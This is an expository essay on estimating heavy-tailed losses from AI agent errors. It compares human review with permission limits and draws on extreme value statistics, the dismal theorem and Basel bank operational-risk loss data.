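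An agent's exposure sets the same kind of ceiling on losses. If permission limits held every loss in the fleet to $5 million, the loss exceeded once in 12,000 errors would be $5 million in every row of the table, and uncertainty about α would not matter at that level. A payment cap alone would not achieve this, because it does not limit indirect losses such as lawsuits and lost customers.

### How agents strain the assumptions

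The formula α/√k for the standard error is valid only if the agents' errors are independent. Agents in a fleet often share a model, instructions and tools, so a single fault can produce the same wrong payment in many accounts. Suppose the 60 errors came from 12 faults, each of which caused five nearly identical losses. The operator would have 12 independent observations, and the 95% range for α would widen to between 0.48 and 1.72.

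In further slides on dependent data, Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) expect the fitted parameters to remain consistent, meaning they approach the true values as data accumulate. However, the usual standard errors can be far too small. Reinsurers, who insure insurance companies, handle this dependence in catastrophe claims by adding up all the claims from one storm or flood and treating the sum as a single claim. An agent operator could likewise record one loss per fault. This would describe the tail more accurately but leave fewer losses to fit.

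The method also assumes that the process producing the losses stays the same. McNeil could adjust the Danish fires for inflation and check that large losses didn't cluster in time. But developers replace AI models every few months. If the fleet's operator changed models every four months, each model would produce about four consequential errors, and an α of 1.1 estimated from four errors has a standard error of 0.55. Statisticians can let the threshold or the parameters vary over time, but Belzile and Davison note that such models need a lot of data.

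Severity may be fairly stable across models, because the cost of a wrong payment depends more on the account than on the model that made it. Records from an older model might therefore still help estimate α, even if the error rate has changed. This argument is weaker when the operator gives each new model wider permissions or longer tasks.

The record must also include every kind of failure. Ahmad and Dobson found a tail index of 1.3 for all large outage events together, but the index was 2.51 for events with miscellaneous causes, 1.03 for those mainly involving trees and about 0.5 for those attributed to weather. The weather figure is uncertain because only 29 of the 558 events were in that group. Still, a utility whose records missed bad weather would have badly underestimated its largest events. An agent log that contains no break-in by an outside attacker has the same gap, and choosing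 a different threshold can't fill it.

Some recorded losses are incomplete. Albrecher and Beirlant describe claims that customers have yet to report and claims that take decades to settle, for which the amount paid so far is only a lower bound. Suppose 15 of the fleet's 60 losses are still growing, perhaps because of lawsuits. If the open cases are otherwise like the rest, the correct estimate of α is the number of settled losses, 45, divided by the same sum of logarithms. This gives 0.83 rather than 1.1, and raises the loss exceeded once in 12,000 errors from $51 million to about $880 million.

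Review can reduce the data available for estimating losses. When a reviewer stops a $3 million payment to the wrong account, no loss occurs and the log may not include the error. An operator who wants to estimate how severe the agents' errors are should record these near misses and what they would have cost.

### Adding information from elsewhere

Albrecher and Beirlant report that insurers with few large losses combine them with data on related risks and with expert opinion, and that they sometimes have to price a risk with no data at all. Each outside source makes the estimate steadier but adds an assumption that the operator can barely test with its own data.

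The most direct approach is for similar operators to pool their records. Ten of them would together have 600 errors, and an α estimate of 1.1 would have a 95% range from about 1.01 to 1.19. The loss that is exceeded once in 12,000 errors would then lie between about $27 million and $110 million, a fourfold range instead of a hundredfold one.

The operators would have to be similar in relevant ways. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, warn banks to filter outside losses for size and scope, and note that contributors may have different minimum amounts for recording losses. The pool may then have to exclude all losses below the highest minimum. If the operators all use the same AI model, one flaw in it could affect them all at once, and their 600 errors would provide much less information than 600 independent ones.

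Expert scenarios can add points to the loss curve beyond the recorded data. Suppose a security engineer judges that an agent will cause a loss above $30 million about once in 50 years, or once in 600 consequential errors. A Pareto tail that starts at $10,000 and passes through this point has an α of 0.80. If a colleague thinks a loss that large would happen once in 200 years, α becomes 0.97. The loss exceeded once in 12,000 errors is about $1.3 billion using the engineer's estimate and $160 million using the colleague's. Experts may estimate the size of a possible loss better than its frequency, because they can work out the size partly from the agent's permissions.

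A Bayesian analysis combines such judgements with the log. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for α based on outside knowledge, and updates it as losses are recorded. For Pareto losses, one common type of prior works like extra errors added to the log. Suppose the operator uses a prior worth 40 errors at an α of 1.5, perhaps taken from insurance claims. Combining it with the 60 recorded errors gives an α of about 1.23, and the loss exceeded once in 12,000 errors is then about $21 million, compared with $51 million from the log alone. The operator should be able to explain why the insurance claims are given two-fifths of the weight.

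Bayesian methods can average over several thresholds instead of relying on one. One such method performed reasonably well in Belzile and Davison's simulations, although no method was best for every distribution.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes "lookalike distributions" for AI systems with hardly any loss history, which borrow a loss distribution from a comparable process. One version draws most losses from the borrowed distribution and the rest, with a small probability ε, from a heavy-tailed one such as the generalized Pareto. Experts at first set ε and the heavy-tailed distribution's shape parameter, ξ. The other version starts from the loss distribution for the process without AI, then refits it or applies Bayesian updates as data arrive. If tests show that the distribution no longer fits, the analyst switches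 to a heavier-tailed family.

Perrier demonstrates the approach on an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages lowered the 95% value at risk, the level that only 5% of outcomes exceed, from 42.8 to 30.6 (in unspecified units of cost or time). It also raised the expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, from 50.5 to 63.1. The simulation shows how AI could make most days better and the worst days worse, but it isn't evidence that AI does so, because Perrier built the rare extreme failures into the model as an assumption.

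The same difficulty would arise in the example fleet. Suppose the operator uses the distribution of errors made by human staff, but adds a 2% chance (ε) that an error instead comes from a Pareto tail starting at $100,000. If the human errors are never very large, the loss exceeded once in 12,000 errors is the loss exceeded once in 240 errors from the tail. That loss is about $7 million if the tail's α is 1.3 and $44 million if α is 0.9. Doubling ε to 4% has a smaller effect, roughly doubling the loss when α is 1.1.

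Perrier expects real data to correct the initial guesses over time. The borrowed part of the distribution would improve fairly quickly, but the heavy tail would improve slowly, because at 12 consequential errors a year and an ε of 2%, the log would gain only about one heavy-tailed error every four years.

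## Decisions when the average loss is infinite or cannot be learned

After five years, the fleet's operator has a 95% range for α of 0.82 to 1.38, which includes values below 1, where the average loss is infinite. The review rule multiplies by average severity, so at an α of 0.9 it can't help the operator set a budget, because it approves any check with some chance of catching a consequential error, even if the check costs $1 million per action.

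### Why the average diverges

Each loss can be divided into layers. The first layer is the $10,000 that every consequential error costs. The second runs from $10,000 to $20,000, the third from $20,000 to $40,000, and each later layer is twice as wide as the one before. A layer adds to the average in proportion to its width and to the chance that a loss reaches it. When α is 1, that chance halves each time the width doubles, so every layer after the first adds the same $6,900 and the total grows without limit. The total also grows without limit at α = 0.9, where each layer adds 7% more than the last. At α = 1.1, each layer adds 7% less than the last, and the total converges to $110,000.

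The St Petersburg paradox presents the same sum as a game. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on, doubling with each extra toss. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out that few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, which makes the game's expected value finite. But it is easy to design another game whose payoffs grow so fast that its expected value is infinite even when money is valued this way.

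When the mean is infinite, a sample's average tends to rise as the sample grows. *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2011) uses a family of heavy-tailed distributions in which the total of n similar losses scales as n^(1/α). The total of Pareto losses with α below 1 scales the same way in large samples, so their average grows as n^(1/α − 1). With α at 0.9, ten times as much data eventually raises the average by about 29%. With α at 0.7, the top of the range that Chen and Wang report for cyber losses, it multiplies the average by 2.7. The average rises in jumps, so an operator could easily mistake a quiet period for convergence.

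### Putting a ceiling on losses

The obvious objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses have a ceiling, which makes their average finite whatever the value of α. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) gives the example of a bank worth $10 billion. An infinite-mean model allows it to lose $15 billion, but for the bank that is the same as losing $10 billion, since either loss destroys it.

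If an error that would have cost more than a ceiling c costs exactly c instead, the average Pareto loss is

m + m × (1 − (m/c)^(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

or m × (1 + ln(c/m)) when α is exactly 1. For the fleet's consequential errors this gives:

| Most that one error can cost | α = 1.1 | α = 1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $46,900 | $56,100 | $68,500 |
| $10 million | $59,900 | $79,100 | $109,500 |
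| $1 billion | $78,400 | $125,100 | $226,200 |
| No ceiling | $110,000 | infinite | infinite |

A ceiling on losses makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the ceiling, and the operator's records contain almost no information about where that ceiling is. At α = 0.9, raising it from $10 million to $1 billion doubles the average, yet sixty recorded errors would probably look the same under either ceiling.

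For some decisions this doesn't matter. Reviewing a consequential action is worth between $38 and $181 across the three rows with a ceiling, so a $2 review is worth its cost in all of them. It does matter for a $60 specialist review, which at α = 0.9 would be worth its cost with a ceiling of $10 million but not with one of $1 million.

The average loss also depends on how the analyst imposes the ceiling. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) distinguishes three methods. One counts every loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling, as in the table. Another assumes that losses above the ceiling cannot happen and spreads their probability over the smaller losses. At α = 0.9 and a $10 million ceiling, this lowers the fleet's average from $109,500 to $89,800.

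Their own method is smoother. They choose a lower limit L and a ceiling H, and convert each loss y into

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The conversion hardly changes losses far below the ceiling H, but it makes a loss equal to H infinite. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto tail to the converted losses, which have no ceiling, and then reverses the conversion to get the "shadow" mean of the original losses.

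Cirillo and Taleb tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses with an α of 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a ceiling of 100 million. The true mean was 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, and the shadow mean was 5,922. So the sample average can be far too low even when losses have a ceiling, and fitting the tail can give a much better estimate. However, they gave the method the correct ceiling, which is the input an operator is least likely to know.

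Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), applied the conversion formula to pandemic deaths, with the world's population as the ceiling. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that the formula is arbitrary. Corral kept their α of 0.617 and calculated the average death toll of pandemics that kill more than 200,000 people. The formula gave 25.7 million, a sharp cut-off at the world's population gave 17.9 million, and a gradual one starting at a hundredth of the population gave 2.6 million. The formula also gives extra probability to pandemics that kill nearly everyone, which Corral calls "clearly unphysical". Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless in such cases and recommends other measures of risk.

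The objection is weaker for AI agents than for pandemics, because an operator can set some of the ceilings. If software blocks every payment above $1 million, the operator knows both the ceiling on a payment and what happens at it.

### What review and permission limits do to the tail

Suppose a check stops a share d of consequential errors, whatever their size. The errors that get through are fewer by the factor (1 − d), but their sizes follow the same distribution, so α stays the same. The loss exceeded once in a given period then shrinks by the factor

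(1 − d)^(1/α)

With d at 80%, this factor is 0.45 when α is 2, 0.23 when α is 1.1 and 0.17 when α is 0.9. Review therefore reduces extreme losses by a larger proportion when the tail is heavier, but those losses start out so much larger that they are still larger after review. An enforced permission limit removes the part of the tail above the limit. The following table compares review with a permission limit for the fleet, which is expected to make one consequential error a month.

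| | Average monthly loss, α = 1.1 | Average monthly loss, α = 0.9 | Single loss exceeded once in 1,000 years, α = 1.1 | The same, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $110,000 | infinite | $51 million | $341 million |
| 80% review | $22,000 | infinite | $12 million | $57 million |
| $1 million limit | $46,900 | $68,500 | $1 million at most | $1 million at most |
| Both | $9,400 | $13,700 | $1 million at most | $1 million at most |

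When α is 1.1, review reduces the average loss more than the limit does, because it also catches the many errors that cost less than $1 million. The limit is better at reducing extreme losses, and its effect on them doesn't depend on α.

Review could match the effect of a limit at any one level of rarity, but the detection rate required depends on α. To bring the once-in-1,000-years loss down to $5 million, reviewers would have to stop 92% of consequential errors if α is 1.1 and 98% if it is 0.9. To bring the once-in-10,000-years loss down to the same amount, they would have to stop 99% if α is 1.1.

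These results assume that large errors are as easy to catch as small ones. If the share of errors that reviewers miss halved with each tenfold increase in loss, α for the missed errors would rise by 0.3. An α of 0.9 would become 1.2, making the average loss finite. If the largest errors were the hardest to spot, review would make the remaining tail heavier. A detection rate measured over all errors can't distinguish these cases, because most errors are small.

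A limit on each loss does not limit the total. Taleb and Cirillo observe that reinsurance contracts nearly always cap each claim, yet a reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and its total loss can far exceed any one cap. Similarly, a faulty agent that makes fifty payments of $1 million stays within a $1 million limit per payment but loses $50 million. The operator therefore needs a daily limit on total payments as well as a limit on each one.

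### Value at risk, expected shortfall and ruin

An operator who can't rely on the average loss can compare controls by value at risk, which is a quantile and so exists for any α. The 99% value at risk of one consequential error is $658,000 at α = 1.1 and $1.67 million at α = 0.9. But the 99% figure doesn't measure how bad the worst 1% of errors are. A new permission that gave each error a 0.5% chance of bankrupting the company could leave the figure almost unchanged.

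Expected shortfall does count those losses, since it is their average. For a Pareto distribution, it equals the value at risk times α/(α − 1). That multiple is 2 when α is 2. It is 11 when α is 1.1, which puts the fleet's 99% expected shortfall at $7.2 million. Like the mean, expected shortfall is infinite when α is 1 or below. Leaving out the smallest 99% of losses doesn't help, because the largest losses make the average infinite and they are still included.

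A ceiling makes expected shortfall finite but leaves it sensitive to the choice of ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb calculated value at risk and expected shortfall for one line of bank business with a fitted α below 1. Lowering the ceiling from 100 billion to 50 billion reduced the 99% value at risk by less than 0.01%, but reduced the expected shortfall by 13%. In the fleet, with α at 0.9, raising the ceiling from $10 million to $100 million doesn't change the 99% value at risk but raises the expected shortfall from $4.9 million to $10.1 million.

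Expected shortfall is hard to estimate even when it exists. For heavy tails and high quantiles, its estimation error is typically much larger than the quantile's, according to *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010). *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that N observations from a Pareto model can't in general be used to estimate probabilities below some constant divided by N. Simulating more losses doesn't easily solve this, because the simulations can converge extremely badly, as Brunner, Piacenza and colleagues show in *Fat tails, expected shortfall and the Monte Carlo method*.

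One substitute is the median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the value at risk, which *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) uses for bank losses. It exists even when the average loss is infinite. But the median of the worst 1% of losses is the 99.5% quantile, so, like the value at risk, it ignores how large the losses beyond it are.

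A third criterion limits the probability of ruin, meaning a loss larger than the organisation can survive. Suppose the fleet's operator has reserves of $20 million. Counting single losses only, the yearly chance of ruin is about 12 × (m/$20 million)^α, or 0.28% at α = 1.1 and 1.3% at α = 0.9. Review lowers this chance in proportion to the share of consequential errors it stops. If the operator will accept no more than 0.1% a year, reviewers must catch 64% of these errors at α = 1.1 and 92% at α = 0.9. The calculation gives a finite answer for every α.

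A limit on ruin is mathematically a limit on value at risk, with the organisation's reserves as the threshold, so it treats a $20 million loss and a $2 billion loss alike if both exceed the reserves. That may suit the owners, who can't lose more than the company, but it ignores the losses that customers and others would bear. Cirillo and Taleb note the same limitation in their ceiling, which covers the bank's own losses but not those that spread through the financial system.

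An operator that runs several agents in sequence can divide its accepted chance of a large loss among them. For example, it might divide a 1% chance into 0.4% for one agent and 0.6% for the next. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use the fact that the chance of at least one agent exceeding a loss limit is at most the sum of the separate chances. Their algorithm searches for the chain of agents and the division that give the lowest value at risk. It counts only the largest loss in the chain, which is a fair approximation to the total when tails are heavy. They tested it on simulated control tasks resembling video games, not on agents that handle money.

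### When sharing losses makes them worse

Organisations usually deal with losses they can't afford by sharing them, through insurance or a mutual fund. If ten operators each agree to pay a tenth of everyone's losses, each pays more often but less each time. With thin-tailed losses, this makes a ruinous bill much less likely.

When the mean loss is infinite, pooling makes a large loss more likely. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that if independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with α at 1 or below, a share in a pool of them is more likely than a single whole loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. The probabilities can be calculated exactly for two losses with α = 1. With the fleet's $10,000 minimum, an operator who bears one such loss alone has a 10% chance of paying more than $100,000. One who pays half of each of two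 independent losses has an 11.5% chance, because the smaller share does not make up for the greater number of losses.

For very large amounts, pooling n losses multiplies the chance of exceeding the amount by about n^(1 − α). With ten operators, the chance rises by 26% at α = 0.9 and doubles at α = 0.7, but falls by 21% at α = 1.1. Chen and colleagues' result can't hold at every amount when the mean is finite, unless the losses are all identical. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions, including one to Pareto losses that differ from one another.

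Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden had already studied how this affects insurance markets. They found, according to Chen and Wang's summary, that insurers facing catastrophe losses may choose not to share them, or not to enter the market at all. In Chen and Wang's own account of trade in infinite-mean risks, firms may swap entire risks, but none ends up with a mixture of risks.

Capping the loss from any one error restores the benefit of sharing losses if the cap is low enough. With a cap of $1 million, ten operators who share losses equally would each pay at most $100,000 for a single error. A very high cap may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Ibragimov and Walden that, for one class of symmetric heavy-tailed risks, diversification still makes the total more spread out when the risks are cut off at a sufficiently large value. An operator that wants affordable insurance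 for its agents therefore has a reason to limit their permissions first.

All of this assumes that the operators' losses are independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could cause losses for many members of a pool at once. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at those suppliers. For society-wide catastrophes, they propose other arrangements, such as government backstops.

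### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that expected-value reasoning can break down even when nobody assumes a heavy tail at the start. His argument, which he calls the "dismal theorem", concerns how much a society should give up now for one more certain unit of consumption in the future.

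In the simplest version, the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose width society has to estimate from n past observations and some prior knowledge. Averaging over all the widths that remain possible turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, whose tail thins out only as a power of the size of the drop in consumption. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the drop, because people who have almost nothing value a little more very highly. For large enough drops, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount society should give up is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but the amount remains infinite for any finite n.

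Weitzman then makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. This floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If that amount is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. As the amount rises without limit, so does what society should give up. Weitzman sees no good way to decide what the amount should be.

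The fleet's operator faces a simpler version of this problem. After 60 errors, the best estimate of α is 1.1, but there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that α is below 1. Averaging over the possible values of α gives an infinite expected loss, and would even if that chance were one in a million.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distributions, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) explains that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. In Weitzman's own derivation, the result becomes finite if prior knowledge makes very wide distributions improbable enough, or if the harm from losing everything has a limit.

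Weitzman had anticipated this reply. Such assumptions replace infinity with a finite number, but that number may be enormous, and it depends on details that nobody can check. (The capped means above are a mild example.) In a later article, Weitzman (2011) says he is more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. The two economists mostly agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a cost-benefit analysis is still a useful guide when it depends on an untestable assumption about the tail.

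Weitzman accepts one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, which is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. Nobody has such knowledge about the climate, but a company that gives an agent narrow permissions creates it, at least for direct losses. The theorem is a greater worry for agents with access to systems such as power grids, where the operator's permissions and funds are a poor guide to how much harm others could suffer.

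### Expected value or the worst case

Suppose the operator can afford the 80% review or the $1 million limit, but not both. The limit costs money too, because it blocks some legitimate payments. At α = 1.1, review saves an expected $88,000 a month and the limit saves $63,100, so an operator who maximises expected value chooses review. At α = 0.9 and with no ceiling on losses, the limit is better, because the average loss is still infinite with review. But this depends on absurdly large losses, since review would again save more if no error could cost more than about $23 billion.

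An operator that prioritizes survival would choose the limit at either value of α. With reserves of $20 million, the limit removes the chance that a single error causes ruin, while review cuts it by four-fifths. *The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 paper by Taleb and others, argues for the same priority when dangers could be ruinous on a large scale.

The usual argument for expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. This holds only if the mean is finite and the operator survives long enough for the averaging to happen. Options whose expected losses are both infinite can still be compared using what Chen and Wang call the "overtaking criterion", which subtracts one option's losses from the other's at each level of probability and then adds up the differences. The criterion correctly ranks review above no review at α = 0.9, but it would approve the review at any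 price, so it can't be used to set a budget.

Giving the worst cases extra weight is also difficult, because somebody has to choose the weight. There is no mathematical reason to prefer a 0.1% yearly limit on the probability of ruin to a 0.01% limit, but at α = 1.1 the stricter limit raises the detection rate the fleet needs from 64% to 96%.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the operator counts the cost of bankruptcy. If α = 0.9 and the company can't lose more than its $20 million, review saves it about $525,000 a year more than the limit does. But the limit also prevents the remaining 0.26% yearly chance of bankruptcy, so it has the better expected value if bankruptcy would cost a further $200 million or so in lost future profits and harm to customers. Below that figure, the two sides still disagree about which control to buy.

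## Bank loss records and the Basel capital models

Sixty errors can't tell the fleet's operator what the tail looks like. Banks have millions of comparable losses on record between them, sorted into common categories since about 2000. Most banks once had no such records, as Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, explain, because collecting them was expensive and nobody required it. That changed when regulators decided that banks should hold capital against these losses. (A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, who bear losses before depositors do.)

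Regulators call this kind of exposure operational risk, the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition comes from Basel II, a set of international bank rules from the mid-2000s. It includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk (Shevchenko 2008, *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*). If a bank's AI agent paid the wrong account, the loss would count as operational, just as it would if a clerk had made the mistake. Business lost because customers left afterwards would not count, so bank loss records understate what a bad action can cost.

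### What the loss records contain

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that writes these rules, has collected loss data from banks several times. Its 2002 paper *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk* covers 27,371 losses at 30 banks from 1998 to 2000, worth €2.6 billion in total. About 59% of the losses were below €10,000, and together they made up 1% of the total value. The 39 losses above €10 million, about one in 700, made up 45% of the value, and none exceeded €100 million.

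A later collection included dozens of losses above that level. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses at 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of that total. The following table uses about 10 million losses from periods when each bank's record-keeping was steady, totaling €64.2 billion before recoveries.

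| Losses of at least | Number of losses | Share of all money lost |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 155,713 | 81% |
| €100,000 | 34,180 | 73% |
| €1 million | 3,582 | 60% |
| €10 million | 374 | 47% |
| €100 million | 41 | 34% |

(The Committee's text gives 41.79% for the top group, but that figure is the median among banks that had a loss that large.)

From €100,000 upwards, each tenfold rise in size cuts the number of losses by a factor of between 9.1 and 9.6. For a Pareto tail this factor is 10^α, so the counts imply an α of 0.96 to 0.98, just below 1, where the mean is infinite. The last step is the least certain because only 41 losses exceed €100 million. The 95% range for α at that step is about 0.83 to 1.09, even assuming the losses are independent. The estimate describes the pool rather than any one bank, since the largest losses come mostly from the banks and activities with the heaviest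 tails.

American losses were even more concentrated. *Results of the 2004 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2005), by the Federal Reserve System and three other US regulators, covers about 1.5 million losses reported by 23 banks, worth $25.9 billion. The five largest losses made up between 35% and 65% of that amount. The regulators gave a range to avoid identifying the banks.

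Shares of the loss count are harder to compare between collections because they depend on the smallest loss the banks record. Six of the American banks set no minimum size for recording losses in most of their business. They supplied 96.3% of the losses but only 21.8% of the total amount lost.

Basel II sorts losses into seven event types. The next table shows how the 2008 losses of €20,000 or more divide among these types in an average year. The averages are calculated from the Committee's totals.

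| Event type | Share of losses | Share of money | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, delivery and process management | 30.6% | 24.9% | €244,000 |
| External fraud | 26.3% | 8.0% | €91,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 18.2% | 52.4% | €866,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 17.5% | 6.0% | €102,000 |
| Internal fraud | 4.2% | 6.1% | €437,000 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 2.0% | 1.2% | €184,000 |
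| Damage to physical assets | 1.2% | 1.4% | €350,000 |

The differences between business lines are larger. Retail banking had 56% of the losses, with an average of about €172,000. Corporate finance had 0.7% of the losses but 28% of the total amount lost, because its average loss was almost €13 million. A bank that assigned every loss the overall average of €300,000 would make the pooling mistake described earlier for the fleet, and would give corporate finance almost no attention.

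These shares of the money lost are unstable, though. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the money lost in the data for 2001, largely because of that year's terrorist attacks in the United States, but only about 1% in the 2008 collection. Across three collections, the Federal Reserve System found that each business line's share of the number of losses stayed similar, but its share of the money lost shifted a great deal, because one or two huge events can change it.

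The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also warned that neither the number of losses nor their total value shows where the risk is greatest. Risk depends on how far losses vary around their expected level. The example fleet's routine errors have the higher expected cost, but if they are independent, their total would typically change by only about $7,000 from year to year. The total for consequential errors could be a few hundred thousand dollars one year and tens of millions in another.

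### Disagreement about the tail

To set capital, banks had to estimate losses much larger than any on record. Two influential studies of the pooled data disagreed about how to do it.

In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli (2004) used more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee, grouped by business line. The paper compared the distributions insurers conventionally use with the peaks-over-threshold method, and found that peaks-over-threshold described the largest losses well. For several business lines, including corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement, the fitted ξ was above 1, so the fitted distributions had no finite mean.

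Dutta and Perry, in *A Tale of Tails*, worked with the American losses from 2004. Alongside extreme value theory and simpler distributions such as the lognormal, they tried flexible ones with four parameters. One of these, the g-and-h distribution, starts with a quantity Y that follows the standard bell curve and stretches it:

X = a + b × ((e^(gY) − 1)/g) × e^(hY²/2)

Here a and b set the location and scale, g sets how lopsided the distribution is, and h sets how heavy the tail is. Dutta and Perry found that some methods, including extreme value theory, might not suit operational losses. They warn that different models can give the same bank "materially different capital estimates", in a passage quoted in *Boston Fed assess op risk models*, a news report on their paper.

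Two careful analysts could disagree so much because of how the g-and-h distribution's tail behaves. When h is positive, the tail eventually resembles a Pareto tail with α = 1/h, but it approaches this limit extremely slowly. Shevchenko cautions that extreme value theory may therefore give inaccurate results for such losses. With g at 2 and h at 0.2, for example, the tail eventually has an α of 5, which makes it fairly light, with a finite mean and variance. But near the loss that one event in 1,000 exceeds, the curve falls as slowly as a Pareto tail with an α of about 1.3, and near the one-in-a-million loss, α still appears to be only 1.7.

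An analyst who fitted a Pareto tail to a few thousand of these losses would conclude that the mean was barely finite, while one who fitted the g-and-h distribution to the same data would see no problem with the mean. The recorded losses might not show which analyst was right, and the two curves would differ most for the rare losses that determined how much capital banks had to hold.

### The Advanced Measurement Approach

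Basel II offered banks three ways to calculate their capital for operational risk. The simplest was to hold 15% of average annual gross income. The second used rates between 12% and 18%, depending on the business line. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could use its own model if its regulator approved. Regulators later withdrew this option.

A bank's own model had to estimate the capital needed to cover its total operational losses in all but one year in a thousand, which is the one-year 99.9% value at risk. Using a model usually lowered the requirement. In the 2008 collection, the typical bank using or preparing to use such a model held capital equal to 10.8% of gross income, compared with 12.8% at other banks, even though it had more large losses for its size.

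The models divided losses into cells. Basel II's grid has 56 cells, one for each combination of the seven event types and eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, agency services, asset management, and retail brokerage. Banks could draw their own grid if they could translate it into this one. In 2004, the American banks with such models used from fewer than 10 cells to more than 100.

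Each model had to draw on four kinds of information. The first was the bank's own losses over at least five years (three for a bank just starting), usually excluding those below about €10,000. These records rarely included the losses that mattered most, and the typical bank in the 2008 collection had no loss of €10 million or more.

Records of losses at other banks helped fill the gap. Some companies sell databases of publicly reported losses, and groups of banks share their records privately. Shevchenko and Peters point out that these sources tend to leave out banks that collapsed, which had the worst losses. In data from six large international banks, de Fontnouvelle, Jordan and their co-authors found that losses of the same event type looked quite similar from bank to bank, which gives some support for borrowing records within a category.

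Banks also had to use scenarios, in which managers and risk specialists estimate how often a loss of a given size might happen. At the typical bank that submitted scenarios in 2008, scenarios made up 93.8% of all data points above €10 million, so most of the information about the tail came from expert judgement.

These experts seem to have imagined a much thinner tail than the one in the pooled losses. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the typical bank's scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. The second figure is only 2.2 times the first, which corresponds to an α of about 2.9. At the α of 0.97 that the recorded losses suggest, it would be nearly 11 times the first. The comparison is rough because both figures are medians across banks and many banks submitted only scenarios expected at least once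 in 1,000 years. Still, an agent operator who asks engineers about worst cases should check whether their answers imply a similarly thin tail.

The last input was evidence about the bank's current controls and business conditions, such as audit scores and staff assessments of their own procedures. It was meant to make the estimate reflect future risks as well as past losses. About half of the 14 American banks with such models in 2004 used this evidence, some to adjust the capital figure directly and others to inform their scenarios.

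### The loss distribution approach

Most banks calculated capital from these inputs using the loss distribution approach, which actuaries had long used for annual claims. The example fleet's consequential errors can serve as a single cell.

The analyst starts with the number of losses in a year. Most of the 14 American banks used the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number a year, the probability of exactly k losses is

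P(N = k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The fleet's λ is 12, so about 96% of years would have between 6 and 19 consequential errors.

Severity needs its own distribution, which many banks built by splicing two curves, often a lognormal for ordinary losses and a generalized Pareto for large ones. They also had to allow for losses below the recording minimum, which were missing from their records. Shevchenko shows that fitting a curve as if those losses never happened can seriously underestimate capital. The correct method is to fit the distribution of losses given that they exceed the minimum, and then raise the frequency to include the ones below it.

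A computer then combines the two distributions. It draws a number of errors for one imaginary year, say 14, then draws 14 losses from the severity distribution and adds them up. It repeats this for perhaps 100,000 imaginary years and sorts the totals. The 100th largest is the estimate of the 99.9% quantile. This estimate still has some sampling error. The true quantile probably lies between the 80th and 120th largest totals, which for the fleet are about 22% above and 15% below the estimate.

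The final step is to combine the cells' capital figures into a total. A bank had to add the figures together, as if every cell would have its one-in-a-thousand year at the same time, unless it could justify its assumptions about how losses in different cells move together. Banks that modeled these connections got totals much closer to the figure for independent cells. In 2008, the typical bank's capital was 8.3% above that figure and 22.4% below the simple sum.

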